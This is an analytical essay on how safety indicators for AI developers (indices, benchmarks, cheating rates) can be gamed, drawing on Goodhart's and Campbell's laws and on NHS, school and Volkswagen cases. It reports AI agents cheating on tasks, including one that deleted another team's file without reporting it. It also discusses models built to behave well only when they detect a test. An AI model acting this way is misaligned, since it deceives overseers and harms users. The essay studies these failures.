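# Does gaming a safety indicator require intent? Deliberate manipulation and good-faith failure in measures of AI safety

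## Safety indicators for AI developers and Goodhart's law

A safety indicator is something observable about an AI company or its models that outsiders use as a sign of safety, which they cannot observe directly. Examples include scores on standard tests (benchmarks), published safety policies and the findings of external testers. Customers, journalists and governments use these indicators to compare frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models.

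A safety indicator can improve without any improvement in safety. Someone may have manipulated it, or an honest team may have worked only on what it measures. Or the model may have become safer, but only in the situations that testers examined. Outsiders often cannot tell these cases apart, although people tend to judge a cheat more harshly than a team that fooled itself.

Goodhart's law is the general problem that an indicator tends to lose its link with what it stands for once people use it as a target. A target here is an indicator that affects the party it measures, such as through its reputation, sales or legal treatment.

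### What outsiders can and cannot see

Much of what makes a developer safe or unsafe is hidden from outsiders, including whether staff feel able to report a problem, how hard a team tried to make a model misbehave before calling it safe, and who can stop a launch. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that, as of January 2026, most outside assessments relied on public information and publicly accessible products. Such information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or reveals whether the developer softened or withheld bad results. Some developers give assessors more access, but usually under individually negotiated contracts, and the developer can influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. The paper proposes four levels of audit. Only the highest would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company, and the paper judges the top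 two not yet feasible.

Outsiders grade AI developers on the evidence available to them. A prominent example is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies: Alibaba Cloud, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Z.ai. The institute's staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous capabilities to protections for whistleblowers. Most of the evidence was public. To fill gaps, the institute sent the companies a 35-question survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators within each domain as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the results. Anthropic came first with a C+ and Mistral last with an F.

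The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what individual companies claim and "must assume official reports are truthful", which it calls a significant limitation given the stakes. Because companies decide what to disclose, reviewers struggle to distinguish a developer with poor practices from one that has good practices but says little about them. For instance, developers rarely publish what they spend on protecting model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so the institute looks at how they assess cybersecurity risks instead. It also acknowledges that it may undervalue safety culture because it concentrates on practices that leave a written record.

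Some of the 37 indicators are only loosely related to safety. One is whether the company completed the Future of Life Institute's own survey, which it can do without changing anything about its models. Policy documents pose a similar problem. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published fuller safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage severe risks. A measure based on the length of these documents would have shown progress, even though the same four companies had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their systems approached danger thresholds.

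Four more of the indicators are scores on existing safety benchmarks, so the Index shares those benchmarks' weaknesses. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 such benchmarks and found that 81% test only for risks the designers had already defined, such as toxic language or a fixed list of jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into bypassing its safeguards). About 79% reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate, and only about a third list the risks they leave out.

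A pass rate can mislead even when everyone reports it honestly. Yu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, failed to refuse each kind of harmful request by how often users make that kind of request. Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and a similar share, 95.1%, of hateful or toxic ones. But users make hateful requests more often, and after the weighting, the estimated frequency of a harmful answer was roughly six times higher for hate than for self-harm.

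Gray Swan, an AI security startup, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker depends much less on what companies say, because Gray Swan's own researchers write and run the tests. One of its 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, cheat on ordinary work. Gray Swan put 20 models through 25 scenarios and published the share of runs in which each one cheated. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a typical case in which an agent assigned to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 62.8%.

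Differences that large are unlikely to be due to chance, but smaller ones could be. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, which removes one way of spoiling the measurement. However, a buyer wants to know how a model will do on thousands of tasks outside the 25 scenarios.

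The people behind both projects want developers to care about the results. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes for a race to the top in which companies compete on safety as well as capability, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, goes further in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, saying that the institute's survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. Tegmark is not a neutral source, and the evidence offered is that more than half the companies now take part, whereas almost none showed interest at first, though xAI, which had answered before, did not answer this time. Still, both indicators are at least on their way to becoming targets. It is reasonable to want this, since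 a grade that developers ignore changes nothing, but it is also the condition under which Goodhart's law applies.

### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The British economist Charles Goodhart stated the idea in 1975, in a paper on monetary policy in the United Kingdom. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives his original wording, that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that the money supply moves with inflation, start targeting the money supply, and find that the two no longer move together. Most people now quote a shorter version, which the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern published in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

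The American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated a parallel law, arguably earlier. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he warned that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more it attracts "corruption pressures" and distorts the process they wanted to monitor. He gave the example of school tests, whose scores are a fair sign of what pupils have learned under normal teaching aimed at general competence. Once teachers teach for the scores, the scores lose that value and the teaching gets worse.

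The two formulations differ in what they imply about intent. In Goodhart's, a regularity collapses, whether or not anyone wanted it to. Campbell's word "corruption" implies people with something to gain, but even Campbell's teachers need not be dishonest. A teacher who drills pupils on likely questions may sincerely believe that this is good teaching.

### Four ways an indicator can fail

The popular version of the law covers many kinds of failure, so Manheim and Garrabrant sorted them by mechanism. In their model, a "regulator" has a goal, G, but can observe only a proxy for it, M. The regulator could be a government or a customer choosing between models. In the simplest case, the regulator sets a threshold for M and accepts whatever scores above it. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising for M breaks the statistical relationship between M and G. They distinguish four variants, and the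 safety examples below illustrate each one.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose the proxy M equals the goal G plus a random error ε. Choosing the highest M favors both a high G and a lucky ε, so the winner's true quality tends to fall short of its score. If G and ε follow bell curves of equal width, a model that scores ten points above average is expected to be only five points better than average. A company that buys whichever of 20 agents has the lowest measured cheating rate should therefore expect somewhat more cheating than was measured. Manheim and Garrabrant call this the most fundamental of the four forms because it affects every inexact measure.

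In extremal Goodhart, the proxy works well over the ordinary range but fails at the extremes. The regulator may have fitted too simple a relationship to too little data, or the relationship may change beyond some point, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can register. For AI agents, a fall in detected cheating from 60% to 20% probably reflects a real change in behaviour. When the detected rate is close to zero, the remaining cheating may be mostly of a kind the grader cannot detect, so a further fall in the score is weak evidence that the agents are cheating less.

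Causal Goodhart arises when a regulator's intervention breaks the correlation between an indicator and what it is meant to measure. Suppose carefully managed developers have tended to publish safety frameworks, so a published framework is a good sign of careful management. If a legislature then requires every developer to publish one, and all of them comply honestly, publication no longer distinguishes careful developers from careless ones.

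Adversarial Goodhart is the only variant that requires a second party whose goals differ from the regulator's. An example would be a developer that wants a good score more than a safe model, and trains the model to behave well only when it detects a test. The other three variants can happen to a regulator acting alone. Manheim and Garrabrant use the example of a teacher who changes pupils' grades to show that the classification depends on who makes the change and what that person wants. The change is causal Goodhart if the teacher is the regulator, but adversarial Goodhart if the teacher works under a regulator who relies on those grades.

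Researchers have since applied the scheme to language models. The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) uses it to draw parallels between optimising a model for benchmarks and optimising it for a learned reward during training, without assuming that all the failures share one cause. The variants often occur together, and a single suspicious score can involve several.

### One score, three histories

An invented case makes the difference concrete. A developer's model cheats in 8% of runs on a public test. The developer's next model cheats in 1%. The numbers are of the size that Gray Swan reports for real models, but the developer and everything it does are fictional. Here are three ways the fall could have come about:

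- Recognition: staff tuned the new model to recognise the test. When it detects the test, it behaves; elsewhere it cheats as often as before.
- Neglect: an honest team wanted to reduce cheating and took the published score as its guide. It worked on the tested scenarios, month after month, and neglected everything else.
- Narrow improvement: the team set out to stop the model cheating anywhere, and the model really did stop, but only in situations like those in the test. Nobody on the team knows about the limit.

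In each case, an outsider sees the same fall of seven percentage points. The indicator gap is the improvement that the indicator shows minus the improvement in what it stands for, which here is users' safety. Suppose that one-tenth of real use resembles the test and that cheating in real use also started at 8%. With recognition, real cheating stays at 8%, so the gap is the full seven points. With narrow improvement, the rate falls to 1% in the tenth of real use that resembles the test and stays at 8% in the rest, which averages 7.3%. Users gain 0.7 points, so the gap is 6.3 points. With neglect, the gap is harder to estimate because the tested scenarios have improved, but the problems that the team set aside may have grown in the meantime. If they have, users could be worse off than under the developer that cheated.

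This report uses "strategic Goodhart" for an indicator gap that someone produces on purpose or knowingly, as in the recognition history. It uses "structural Goodhart" for a gap that arises from incentives, selection or the limits of the measure, though nobody means to mislead. Structural Goodhart includes both neglect and narrow improvement. Both terms are specific to this report.

Strategic Goodhart is similar but not identical to Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant. Their variant includes cobra effects, named after a story from colonial India in which the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The breeders knew what they were doing, but the definition requires only that an incentive leaves someone's goals imperfectly aligned with the regulator's and that the person's response breaks the measure. If the developer in the neglect history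 paid its team a bonus for the score, that team could fit the definition without meaning to deceive anyone.

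## What counts as gaming, and what counts as intent

A team that sincerely works for a bonus tied to its safety score may or may not be gaming the test, depending on what "gaming" means. There are at least three accounts. On the intent account, gaming is subverting a measure on purpose. On the effect account, it is any act that raises the score without raising the quality the score is meant to measure. On the selection account, a practice is gaming if it persists because it raises the score, whatever anyone believes about it.

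### Three accounts of gaming

The intent account fits the work of Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, on the English National Health Service. In the early 2000s the government scored each health organisation on about 50 kinds of target, published the result as a star rating, and put managers' jobs at risk if they did badly. Bevan and Hood define gaming as "reactive subversion", such as hitting a target while missing its point, or letting performance slip where no target applies. They sort the people and organisations under measurement into four types by motive:

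- Saints may not share all the government's goals, but they report their own failures. In 2000 St George's, a London hospital trust, twice drew attention to bad runs in its heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the work itself.
- Honest triers broadly share the goals. They do not volunteer their failures, but they do not fiddle the data either. In the 1990s the Bristol Royal Infirmary made no attempt to conceal very high death rates in its children's heart surgery.
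- Reactive gamers also broadly share the goals, but they game the system if they have a reason and an opportunity. When the government wanted family doctors to see patients within 48 hours, many local health bodies would not book appointments any further ahead.
- Rational maniacs reject the goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. The example is Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients and seemed able to stop when he thought he was under suspicion.

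According to Bevan and Hood, only reactive gamers and rational maniacs engage in gaming. This does not quite fit their own definition, since an honest trier who puts every effort into the measured work may also let the unmeasured work slip. Bevan and Hood also expect honest organisations to drift towards reactive gaming as they learn what they lose by not gaming.

It can also be hard to tell the types apart. Bevan and Hood cite an official inquiry that found nine hospital trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Junior staff made some of the adjustments by following established but incorrect procedures, while other adjustments looked like deliberate manipulation. On the intent account, only the deliberate ones are gaming, though both kinds made the published figures wrong.

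*Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (Miller, Milli and Hardt, 2019) defines gaming as changing something about yourself because an algorithm will judge you, in a way that raises your score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. The definition doesn't require a wish to mislead. In the paper's example, a software company's hiring algorithm gives credit for contributions to open-source projects, so applicants contribute more. If contributing makes people better engineers, the applicants improve. But if skilled engineers just tend to contribute more, and contributing teaches applicants nothing, their scores rise without any gain in skill. They are then gaming the algorithm, even if every one of them expected to learn something.

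Formally, let Y be a person's true quality and f the rule that scores people on their observable features x. Each person picks the change a that maximises f(x + a) − c(a; x), the new score minus the cost of the change. The improvement that the rule brings about is

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt] − E[Y].

The rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. People in this model try to raise their scores, but I(f) does not depend on whether they intend to deceive anyone.

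Miller and colleagues show that a rule that scores only a symptom of quality does not always encourage gaming. Suppose that a cause X raises quality Y, that quality shows up in a symptom Z, and that the rule scores only Z. People could fake Z directly. But suppose also that raising X by a and Z by b takes effort ½a² − ½ab + ⅝b², where the negative middle term makes it easier to raise both together. The best response is then to raise Z by 1 and X by ½. Quality rises by half a point, although nobody was aiming at it, while the score rises by a full point, which leaves an indicator gap of half a point. A rule can therefore pass the causal test for improvement and still exaggerate how much people have improved.

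The selection account draws on *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016). Smaldino and McElreath wanted to explain why poor research methods survive decades of criticism. Laboratories use different methods, and some methods yield more publishable results. Researchers who publish more get the jobs and train the students, who inherit their methods. In the paper's computer model of this process, nobody cheats, yet methods get worse and false discoveries multiply. Having other laboratories repeat the experiments slows the decline but does not stop it.

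Smaldino and McElreath also looked at statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real effect. Across 44 reviews of the social and behavioural sciences published between 1960 and 2011, average power to detect small effects was only 0.24, and it did not rise over time. They call their empirical evidence persuasive but not conclusive, since researchers might also choose weak methods strategically.

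Smaldino and McElreath do not call this process gaming, but it could easily operate in an AI company. A developer might try several training recipes, keep whichever gives the best safety score, and pass it on to new staff who never learn why the developer chose it. Smaldino and McElreath also point out that cheats may invent a trick that then spreads because it succeeds. People who adopt the trick later could be acting entirely in good faith.

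### Does gaming require intent?

One argument for the intent account is that gaming is a form of cheating and cheating requires intent, so gaming requires intent. The conclusion follows if both premises are true and "cheating" has the same meaning in each.

The legal philosopher Stuart Green supports the premise that cheating requires intent. A review of his book *Lying, Cheating, and Stealing* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes his definition of cheating as breaking "a fair and fairly enforced rule" with the intent to gain an advantage over someone in a cooperative relationship with the cheat. The cheat need not intend to deceive, as in Green's example of a driver who passes a traffic jam on the shoulder of the road. By the same reasoning, a developer could cheat on an indicator openly.

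Government testers of AI use the word "cheating" more loosely. Hamin and Edelman, writing in 2025 for the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, say that a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task is supposed to measure and how the task works in practice, in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". The UK's AI Security Institute applies the label "without necessarily implying deceptive intent". A defender of the premise can reply that these are technical definitions for machines, whose intentions are hard to establish, and that they have little bearing on companies. I think that reply is fair, but testers evidently find it useful to define cheating without reference to intent.

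The premise that gaming is a form of cheating is weaker. A cheat in Green's sense breaks a rule, and much gaming breaks none. The health bodies that stopped booking appointments more than 48 hours ahead met the target as written. Philosophy Now's *Galahad vs Odysseus* extends "cheating" to unwritten rules. In tennis matches without an umpire, players who call a ball out when they suspect it was in violate only an informal code, yet everyone regards them as cheats. Even this broader definition leaves out some gaming, because AI researchers' informal code forbids training on test questions but not working hardest on what a test covers. At most, then, the argument shows that some gaming requires intent.

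A better reason to keep the word "gaming" for intended acts is that the word is an accusation. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that sorting behaviour into gaming and improvement often reflects a moral judgement, usually from the viewpoint of whoever runs the system. If a journalist writes that a company gamed its safety tests, most readers will conclude that it did so on purpose, whatever definition the journalist had in mind. An honest team could lose its reputation over a flaw in the test, and other teams that found such flaws would have a reason to keep quiet.

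Under US rules on research fraud, a finding of misconduct likewise requires that someone acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, according to National Law Review's *Research Misconduct*. An honest mistake does not count, even if it leads to the same false result being published. The drawback of such a strict definition is that outsiders can seldom prove what anyone was thinking. They can still say that there is an indicator gap without accusing anyone.

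### From purpose to blameless error

The misconduct rule covers recklessness, which few people would call intent. Criminal lawyers have worked out careful definitions of the states of mind between a plan and an accident. The *Model Penal Code*, in UMKC School of Law's selection, is a template for US criminal statutes that defines purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. The list below applies those four to a developer whose published score overstates the safety of its model, and adds wilful blindness and blameless error:

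- Purpose: the developer's conscious object is to create the gap. It trains the model to recognise the test so that the score will mislead people.
- Knowledge: the developer is practically certain that there will be a gap, whether or not it wants one. It publishes the score after learning that the model had trained on the test questions.
- Wilful blindness: the developer believes that a gap is highly probable and takes deliberate steps to avoid finding out.
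- Recklessness: the developer consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of a gap. It suspects a leak and publishes anyway.
- Negligence: the developer is unaware of such a risk but should be aware of it. It never thought to search the training data for test questions, as any careful team would have done.
- Blameless error: the developer took reasonable care, and the gap arose all the same.

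Wilful blindness is the hardest of these to place. The US Supreme Court set out its two requirements, the belief and the deliberate steps, in the patent case Global-Tech v. SEB (2011; text at FindLaw). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied all but the cosmetic features of a French firm's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court ruled that indifference to a known risk does not amount to knowledge, but that a jury could find Pentalpha had gone further and blinded itself. By this standard, an executive who suspects a leak is wilfully blind if they forbid staff to check for it, but reckless if they only fail to ask.

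These lines are difficult to draw even with a full description of the facts. *The Language of Mens Rea* describes earlier experiments in which people had "profound difficulty" sorting some of the Code's mental states, especially recklessness. The lines are much harder to draw from a published score alone.

Strategic Goodhart covers purpose and knowledge, and it makes sense to include wilful blindness, since courts treat it as equivalent to knowledge. Recklessness, negligence and blameless error belong to structural Goodhart, because nobody means to mislead. Recklessness is still not good faith, because a reckless team chooses to ignore its doubts about its score, whereas a negligent team may honestly believe its score.

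### Whose intent counts

A company's staff may be in several of these states at once. An engineer might secretly tune a model to the test to earn a bonus, and an executive might then publish the score in good faith. The engineer produced the gap on purpose and the executive made an innocent mistake, but it is less clear which description, if either, fits the company.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* describes a "simple summative account", on which a group believes or intends something if and only if all or most of its members do. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert objects that a shared belief is not enough. Every member of a philosophy department might privately believe that eating meat is immoral but be afraid to say so, and it would be odd to call that the department's view. Likewise, employees' private doubts about a benchmark, however widespread, may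 not count as the company's.

A group can also reach a conclusion that all its members reject. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, Pettit (2003) imagines three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these conditions and so opposes the sacrifice. But if the chair takes a vote on each condition separately, all three pass by two to one, and the group accepts the sacrifice.

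Pettit argues that groups that reason in this way are intentional subjects in their own right. A committee that approved safety scores by voting on separate conditions could similarly endorse a score that no member would have endorsed alone. The company's official position would be that the score was sound, and possibly no one there would have lied.

Split knowledge causes a different difficulty. Suppose that one engineer knows a certain file went into the training data, a second knows that the file contains test questions, and a press officer who knows neither fact announces the score. Between them the staff have enough information to see that the score is unreliable, but none of them can see it. US courts have disagreed about such cases:

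- In a 1987 criminal case against the Bank of New England, the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, allowed what all the employees knew to be added together, according to Mondaq (2010). By that rule, the developer knew.
- The D.C. Circuit (2010) rejected this approach under the False Claims Act, which penalises false claims for government money. Crowell & Moring's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes its objection to "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge". By that rule, the developer did not know.
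- The Fourth Circuit took a middle position in 2003, as Crowell & Moring's *Fourth Circuit Interprets Corporate Knowledge And Materiality Under FCA* (2004) describes. One employee's knowledge of the facts was enough, even without evidence that this person knew about the false statement. By that rule, the developer would have known if a single engineer had held both facts.

Adding up what individual employees know discourages companies from keeping their staff uninformed, but it also attributes knowledge to a company when nobody there could have acted on it. It works even less well for establishing purpose, because the combined knowledge may show that a gap exists without showing that anyone planned to create it.

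### Four hard cases

The three accounts disagree most when motive and result come apart.

| Case | Intent account | Effect account | Selection account |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer writes a policy only to please an index, and the policy works well | Probably not gaming | Not gaming | Gaming, if the policy survives because of the index |
| A manager suspects a gap and does not look | Gaming only if wilful blindness counts as intent and the manager took steps to avoid finding out | The act that raised the score is gaming; the manager's silence is not | Gaming, if not looking persists because it protects the score |
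| An attempt to game a test makes the model safer by accident | Gaming, or at least an attempt at it | Not gaming | Gaming, if the method survives because of the score |
| A team never learns that its test leaked into training | Not gaming | Gaming | Gaming only if the leak helps the training recipe to survive |

The policy case is a problem for the selection account. A developer that cares only about its grade may keep a policy solely because the index rewards it, but if the policy makes its models safer, the index has worked as intended. The account therefore needs to add that a practice is gaming only if it does not raise the quality being measured. Motive still helps predict what the developer will do, because it will probably drop the policy if the index stops rewarding it.

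The manager who does not look has a parallel in the health service. Nobody systematically audited the data behind the star ratings, and Bevan and Hood say that a suspicious mind could see this as a "Nelson's eye" game, in which those at the centre of government avoid looking for evidence that might spoil their reported successes. The name refers to the British admiral who held a telescope to his blind eye. If that is gaming, the intent account has to cover more than people who alter figures or plan to mislead. The effect account also has trouble with this case, because failing to look does not raise a score, although it can keep an inflated one in place for years.

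In the accidental improvement case, a team trains its model to behave well whenever it detects a test, and the model ends up behaving well everywhere. The team tried to create an indicator gap but failed, so this is not strategic Goodhart. Users are safer and have no grounds for complaint about this model, but they have reason to distrust the team's next one.

The undetected leak counts as gaming on the effect account, which sounds unjust because the team did nothing underhand. Whether the team was negligent or had no reasonable way of finding the leak affects how much blame it deserves, but a customer choosing a model has to discount the score by the same amount either way.

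### Why "adversarial" does not mean "intended"

People can fit Manheim and Garrabrant's category of adversarial Goodhart without meaning to mislead anyone, as the team that works for a bonus does. The category is therefore not the same as gaming on the intent account, though the two can look alike.

Manheim and Garrabrant describe a subtype of adversarial Goodhart called the non-causal cobra effect, in which someone responds to a regulator's incentive by selecting for high values of the measure, which creates extremal Goodhart or makes regressional Goodhart worse. Suppose a government rewards high safety scores, and a developer honestly tests 50 candidate models and releases the one that scores best. Part of the winning score is probably luck, so the score overstates the model's safety. This would be ordinary regressional Goodhart if the government had picked the model itself, but it counts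 as adversarial because the developer picked it in response to an incentive. The developer may still sincerely believe that it chose the safest model.

Deliberate manipulation can also fall outside the adversarial category. If the teacher who changes pupils' grades is also the regulator, the case counts as causal Goodhart. Manheim's follow-up essay, *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, calls causal Goodhart "always a mistake of understanding", but that description fits poorly when someone changes grades on purpose.

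## Deliberate manipulation and the evidence that reveals it

An outsider trying to show strategic Goodhart has to establish that an indicator gap exists and that someone produced it on purpose or knowingly. The gap is usually easier to establish, because a second measurement can reveal it. Proving intent normally takes documents, witnesses or a pattern that honest people would be very unlikely to produce.

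### Four forms of manipulation

The simplest form of deliberate manipulation is false reporting, in which someone records a figure they know to be wrong. The false figure does not match any independent record of the same events. English hospitals reported that they dealt with 96% of emergency patients within four hours in 2004–05, but only 77% of patients in a survey remembered being dealt with in that time, according to Bevan and Hood. These figures are stronger evidence of a mismatch than of lying, because patients may misjudge a long wait, and auditors had found weaknesses in how hospitals recorded times.

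Selective disclosure is harder to spot because every published figure can be true. A developer might run a safety test ten times and publish the best result, or quietly drop a benchmark that its new model did badly on. Outsiders can notice the missing results only if they know what the developer tested. Choosing what to publish is deliberate, but the person choosing may believe that the discarded runs were faulty.

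Someone can also move cases across a threshold so that failures count as passes. English hospitals had to admit emergency patients to a bed within 12 hours, and some met the target by putting trolleys in hallways and counting them as beds. When people alter borderline records, they leave a surplus of cases just inside the limit and a shortage just outside it. A surplus alone does not prove that anyone altered the records, since staff may work hardest on cases about to breach the limit.

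Finally, an organisation can prepare a special version for the test. In surveys by the British Medical Association, doctors reported that hospitals widely drafted in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waiting times. This kind of manipulation leaves a trace because performance changes when the test starts or stops. The change shows that the result does not represent ordinary conditions, but an honest organisation can leave the same trace if the test happens to be easier than real use.

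### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

English ambulance services had a target of responding within eight minutes to 75% of calls that might be immediately life-threatening. From 2002 the target counted heavily in the government's star ratings, and a service that managed less than 65% received no stars. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (Bevan and Hamblin, 2009) reports that three services met the target in 2000–01 and 26 of 31 did in 2004–05.

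During an inspection, the Commission for Health Improvement, then the health service's inspectorate, found that one ambulance service had "corrected" some response times from over eight minutes to under eight. It then examined the recorded times of every ambulance service in England. Normally the number of calls declines gradually as response times get longer, with some noise but no jump at eight minutes. Several services had a bulge or a spike at eight minutes, followed by a sudden drop.

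To measure the drop, the commission fitted a trend to the number of calls with recorded times between 7:01 and 8:00, used it to predict the number between 8:01 and 9:00, and compared the prediction with the actual number. In most of the cases it judged significant, the actual number lay outside the 95% prediction interval. The commission concluded that about a third of services had corrected their times.

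One service had a spike at eight minutes because its staff entered many of the times by hand and rounded them to the nearest minute. This rounding also produced spikes at all the other whole minutes. An investigator who looked only at the eight-minute mark might have wrongly accused the service of cheating.

The commission also estimated that even the most dramatic corrections raised a service's performance by at most 6%, while performance had improved by up to 20% since 1999. A score can reflect both manipulation and genuine progress, so proof of manipulation does not show that the whole gain is false.

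Some kinds of manipulation would not have left a spike. Staff at many services alleged that control rooms classified a call as life-threatening only if they expected an ambulance to arrive in time, or reclassified it afterwards. Downgrading a late call removes it from the figures. The commission found hard evidence of this only once, but the share of emergency calls that services put in the top category varied fivefold, so the practice could have been more common.

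As for intent, the commission mainly blamed a culture in which staff felt under pressure to record the "right" answer. Some staff may have believed they were fixing errors, since services disagreed about when the clock should start and some had not synchronised their clocks. That explanation became less plausible with time. Auditors later found that control-room staff in Wiltshire had changed the times of nearly 600 of the most urgent calls between April 2005 and July 2006, up to three years after the commission had identified Wiltshire as one of the worst offenders. The service had changed leaders at least twice in between, so it is less clear what the managers at the time knew.

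### Cheating by teachers in Chicago

In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and administrators in Chicago's public schools between 1993 and 2000. They had each pupil's answer to every question on the city's annual reading and maths tests for more than 40,000 classes. They combined two signs of cheating, neither of which is convincing alone.

The first was a jump in a class's scores that did not last. If pupils have really learned more, they should keep much of the gain the following year, whereas a gain that comes from altered answers should vanish. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against the others on a scale from 0 to 1, for the year in question and for the year after, and calculated

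SCORE = (rank of this year's gain)² + (1 − rank of next year's gain)².

Suppose a class gains more than 98% of other classes this year but only 5% of them next year. Its SCORE is 0.96 + 0.90 = 1.86, close to the maximum of 2. A class with an excellent teacher might make the same gain this year and an average gain next year, for a SCORE of 0.96 + 0.25 = 1.21.

The second sign was a suspicious pattern of answers. Jacob and Levitt looked for unlikely blocks of identical answers to consecutive questions, unusually strong agreement among answers across the class, agreement concentrated on a few questions, and pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. A teacher who changes the same six answers on 15 answer sheets could produce all four patterns.

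Each sign has innocent causes. Scores can jump by luck, and pupils may give similar answers because their teacher spent months on fractions. In most classes, the two signs were only weakly related. The share of classes whose scores jumped and then fell rose steeply only among those with the most suspicious answers. Jacob and Levitt used the weak relationship in ordinary classes to estimate how many of these most suspicious classes would have such scores without cheating, and attributed the excess to cheating. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in at least 4 to 5% of classrooms a year. Different cut-offs gave figures from 3.4% to 5.6%.

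They then tested the method on simulated cases. When they changed six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the cheating less than 60% of the time. When they simulated a good teacher who raised scores by the same amount, it wrongly flagged the class only 2% of the time.

In 2002, the school system allowed a stronger check by letting the two economists help choose classes to retest. *Catching Cheating Teachers* (Jacob and Levitt, 2002) describes the results for 117 classrooms. Specially trained staff gave the retest a few weeks after the original test and guarded the answer sheets closely. The table shows the reading results, in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year.

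| Type of classroom | Gain from 2001 to the original 2002 test | Change from the original to the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious answers and a large gain | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Suspicious answers without a large gain | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gain with normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The retest worked as an audit measure, a second measure of the same thing that nobody was using as a target. If pupils had just tried less hard on a test that didn't count, scores in the classes with large gains and normal answers should have fallen too, but those classes kept their gains. The maths results were similar but less clear-cut. The main group of suspects lost 10.7 points, and the classes with normal answers lost 3.3.

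This is about as close as statistics alone can come to showing intent, but it does not identify a culprit. Jacob and Levitt could not tell whether a teacher had altered answer sheets, read out answers or taught a passage from a leaked test, and in some schools an administrator may have been responsible. In an earlier version of their main paper, they note that they could not be certain about any single classroom. If 100 classes look suspicious and 20 of them would look that way by chance, each has on average an 80% probability of having cheated. That is a good reason to investigate a teacher, but not to dismiss one. Chicago opened investigations into 29 classrooms based on the retests.

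Jacob and Levitt also left out a practice that seemed common. In many classes, almost every pupil ended the test with a long run of the same letter, as if a teacher had filled in the blanks. But the test had no penalty for wrong answers, so it was sensible to tell pupils to fill any blanks with "C", and a teacher could say they had done that.

### Volkswagen and the emissions test

US regulators tested cars' emissions of nitrogen oxides in a laboratory, where each car ran on rollers and followed a published pattern of speeds. For *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014), Thompson, Carder and colleagues fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. Two of them, both Volkswagens, were well below the legal limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to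 20 times.

The researchers ruled out some innocent explanations. They checked the cars for faults before testing them on the road, and they ran the tests with warm engines, which should have kept emissions down. The third car used the same type of exhaust treatment as one of the Volkswagens and stayed at or below the limit except on hilly rural roads, so the technology could work outside a laboratory.

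Even so, the study established only a gap between road and laboratory emissions. Thompson and colleagues accused nobody and confined their conclusions to the three cars. Carder said that a difference of three to four times would not be surprising, according to WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017). A factor of 35 is much harder to explain, but a badly designed system could in principle have produced it. One of the Volkswagens met the limit on flat stretches of highway under cruise control, which is consistent with a system that works poorly on hills.

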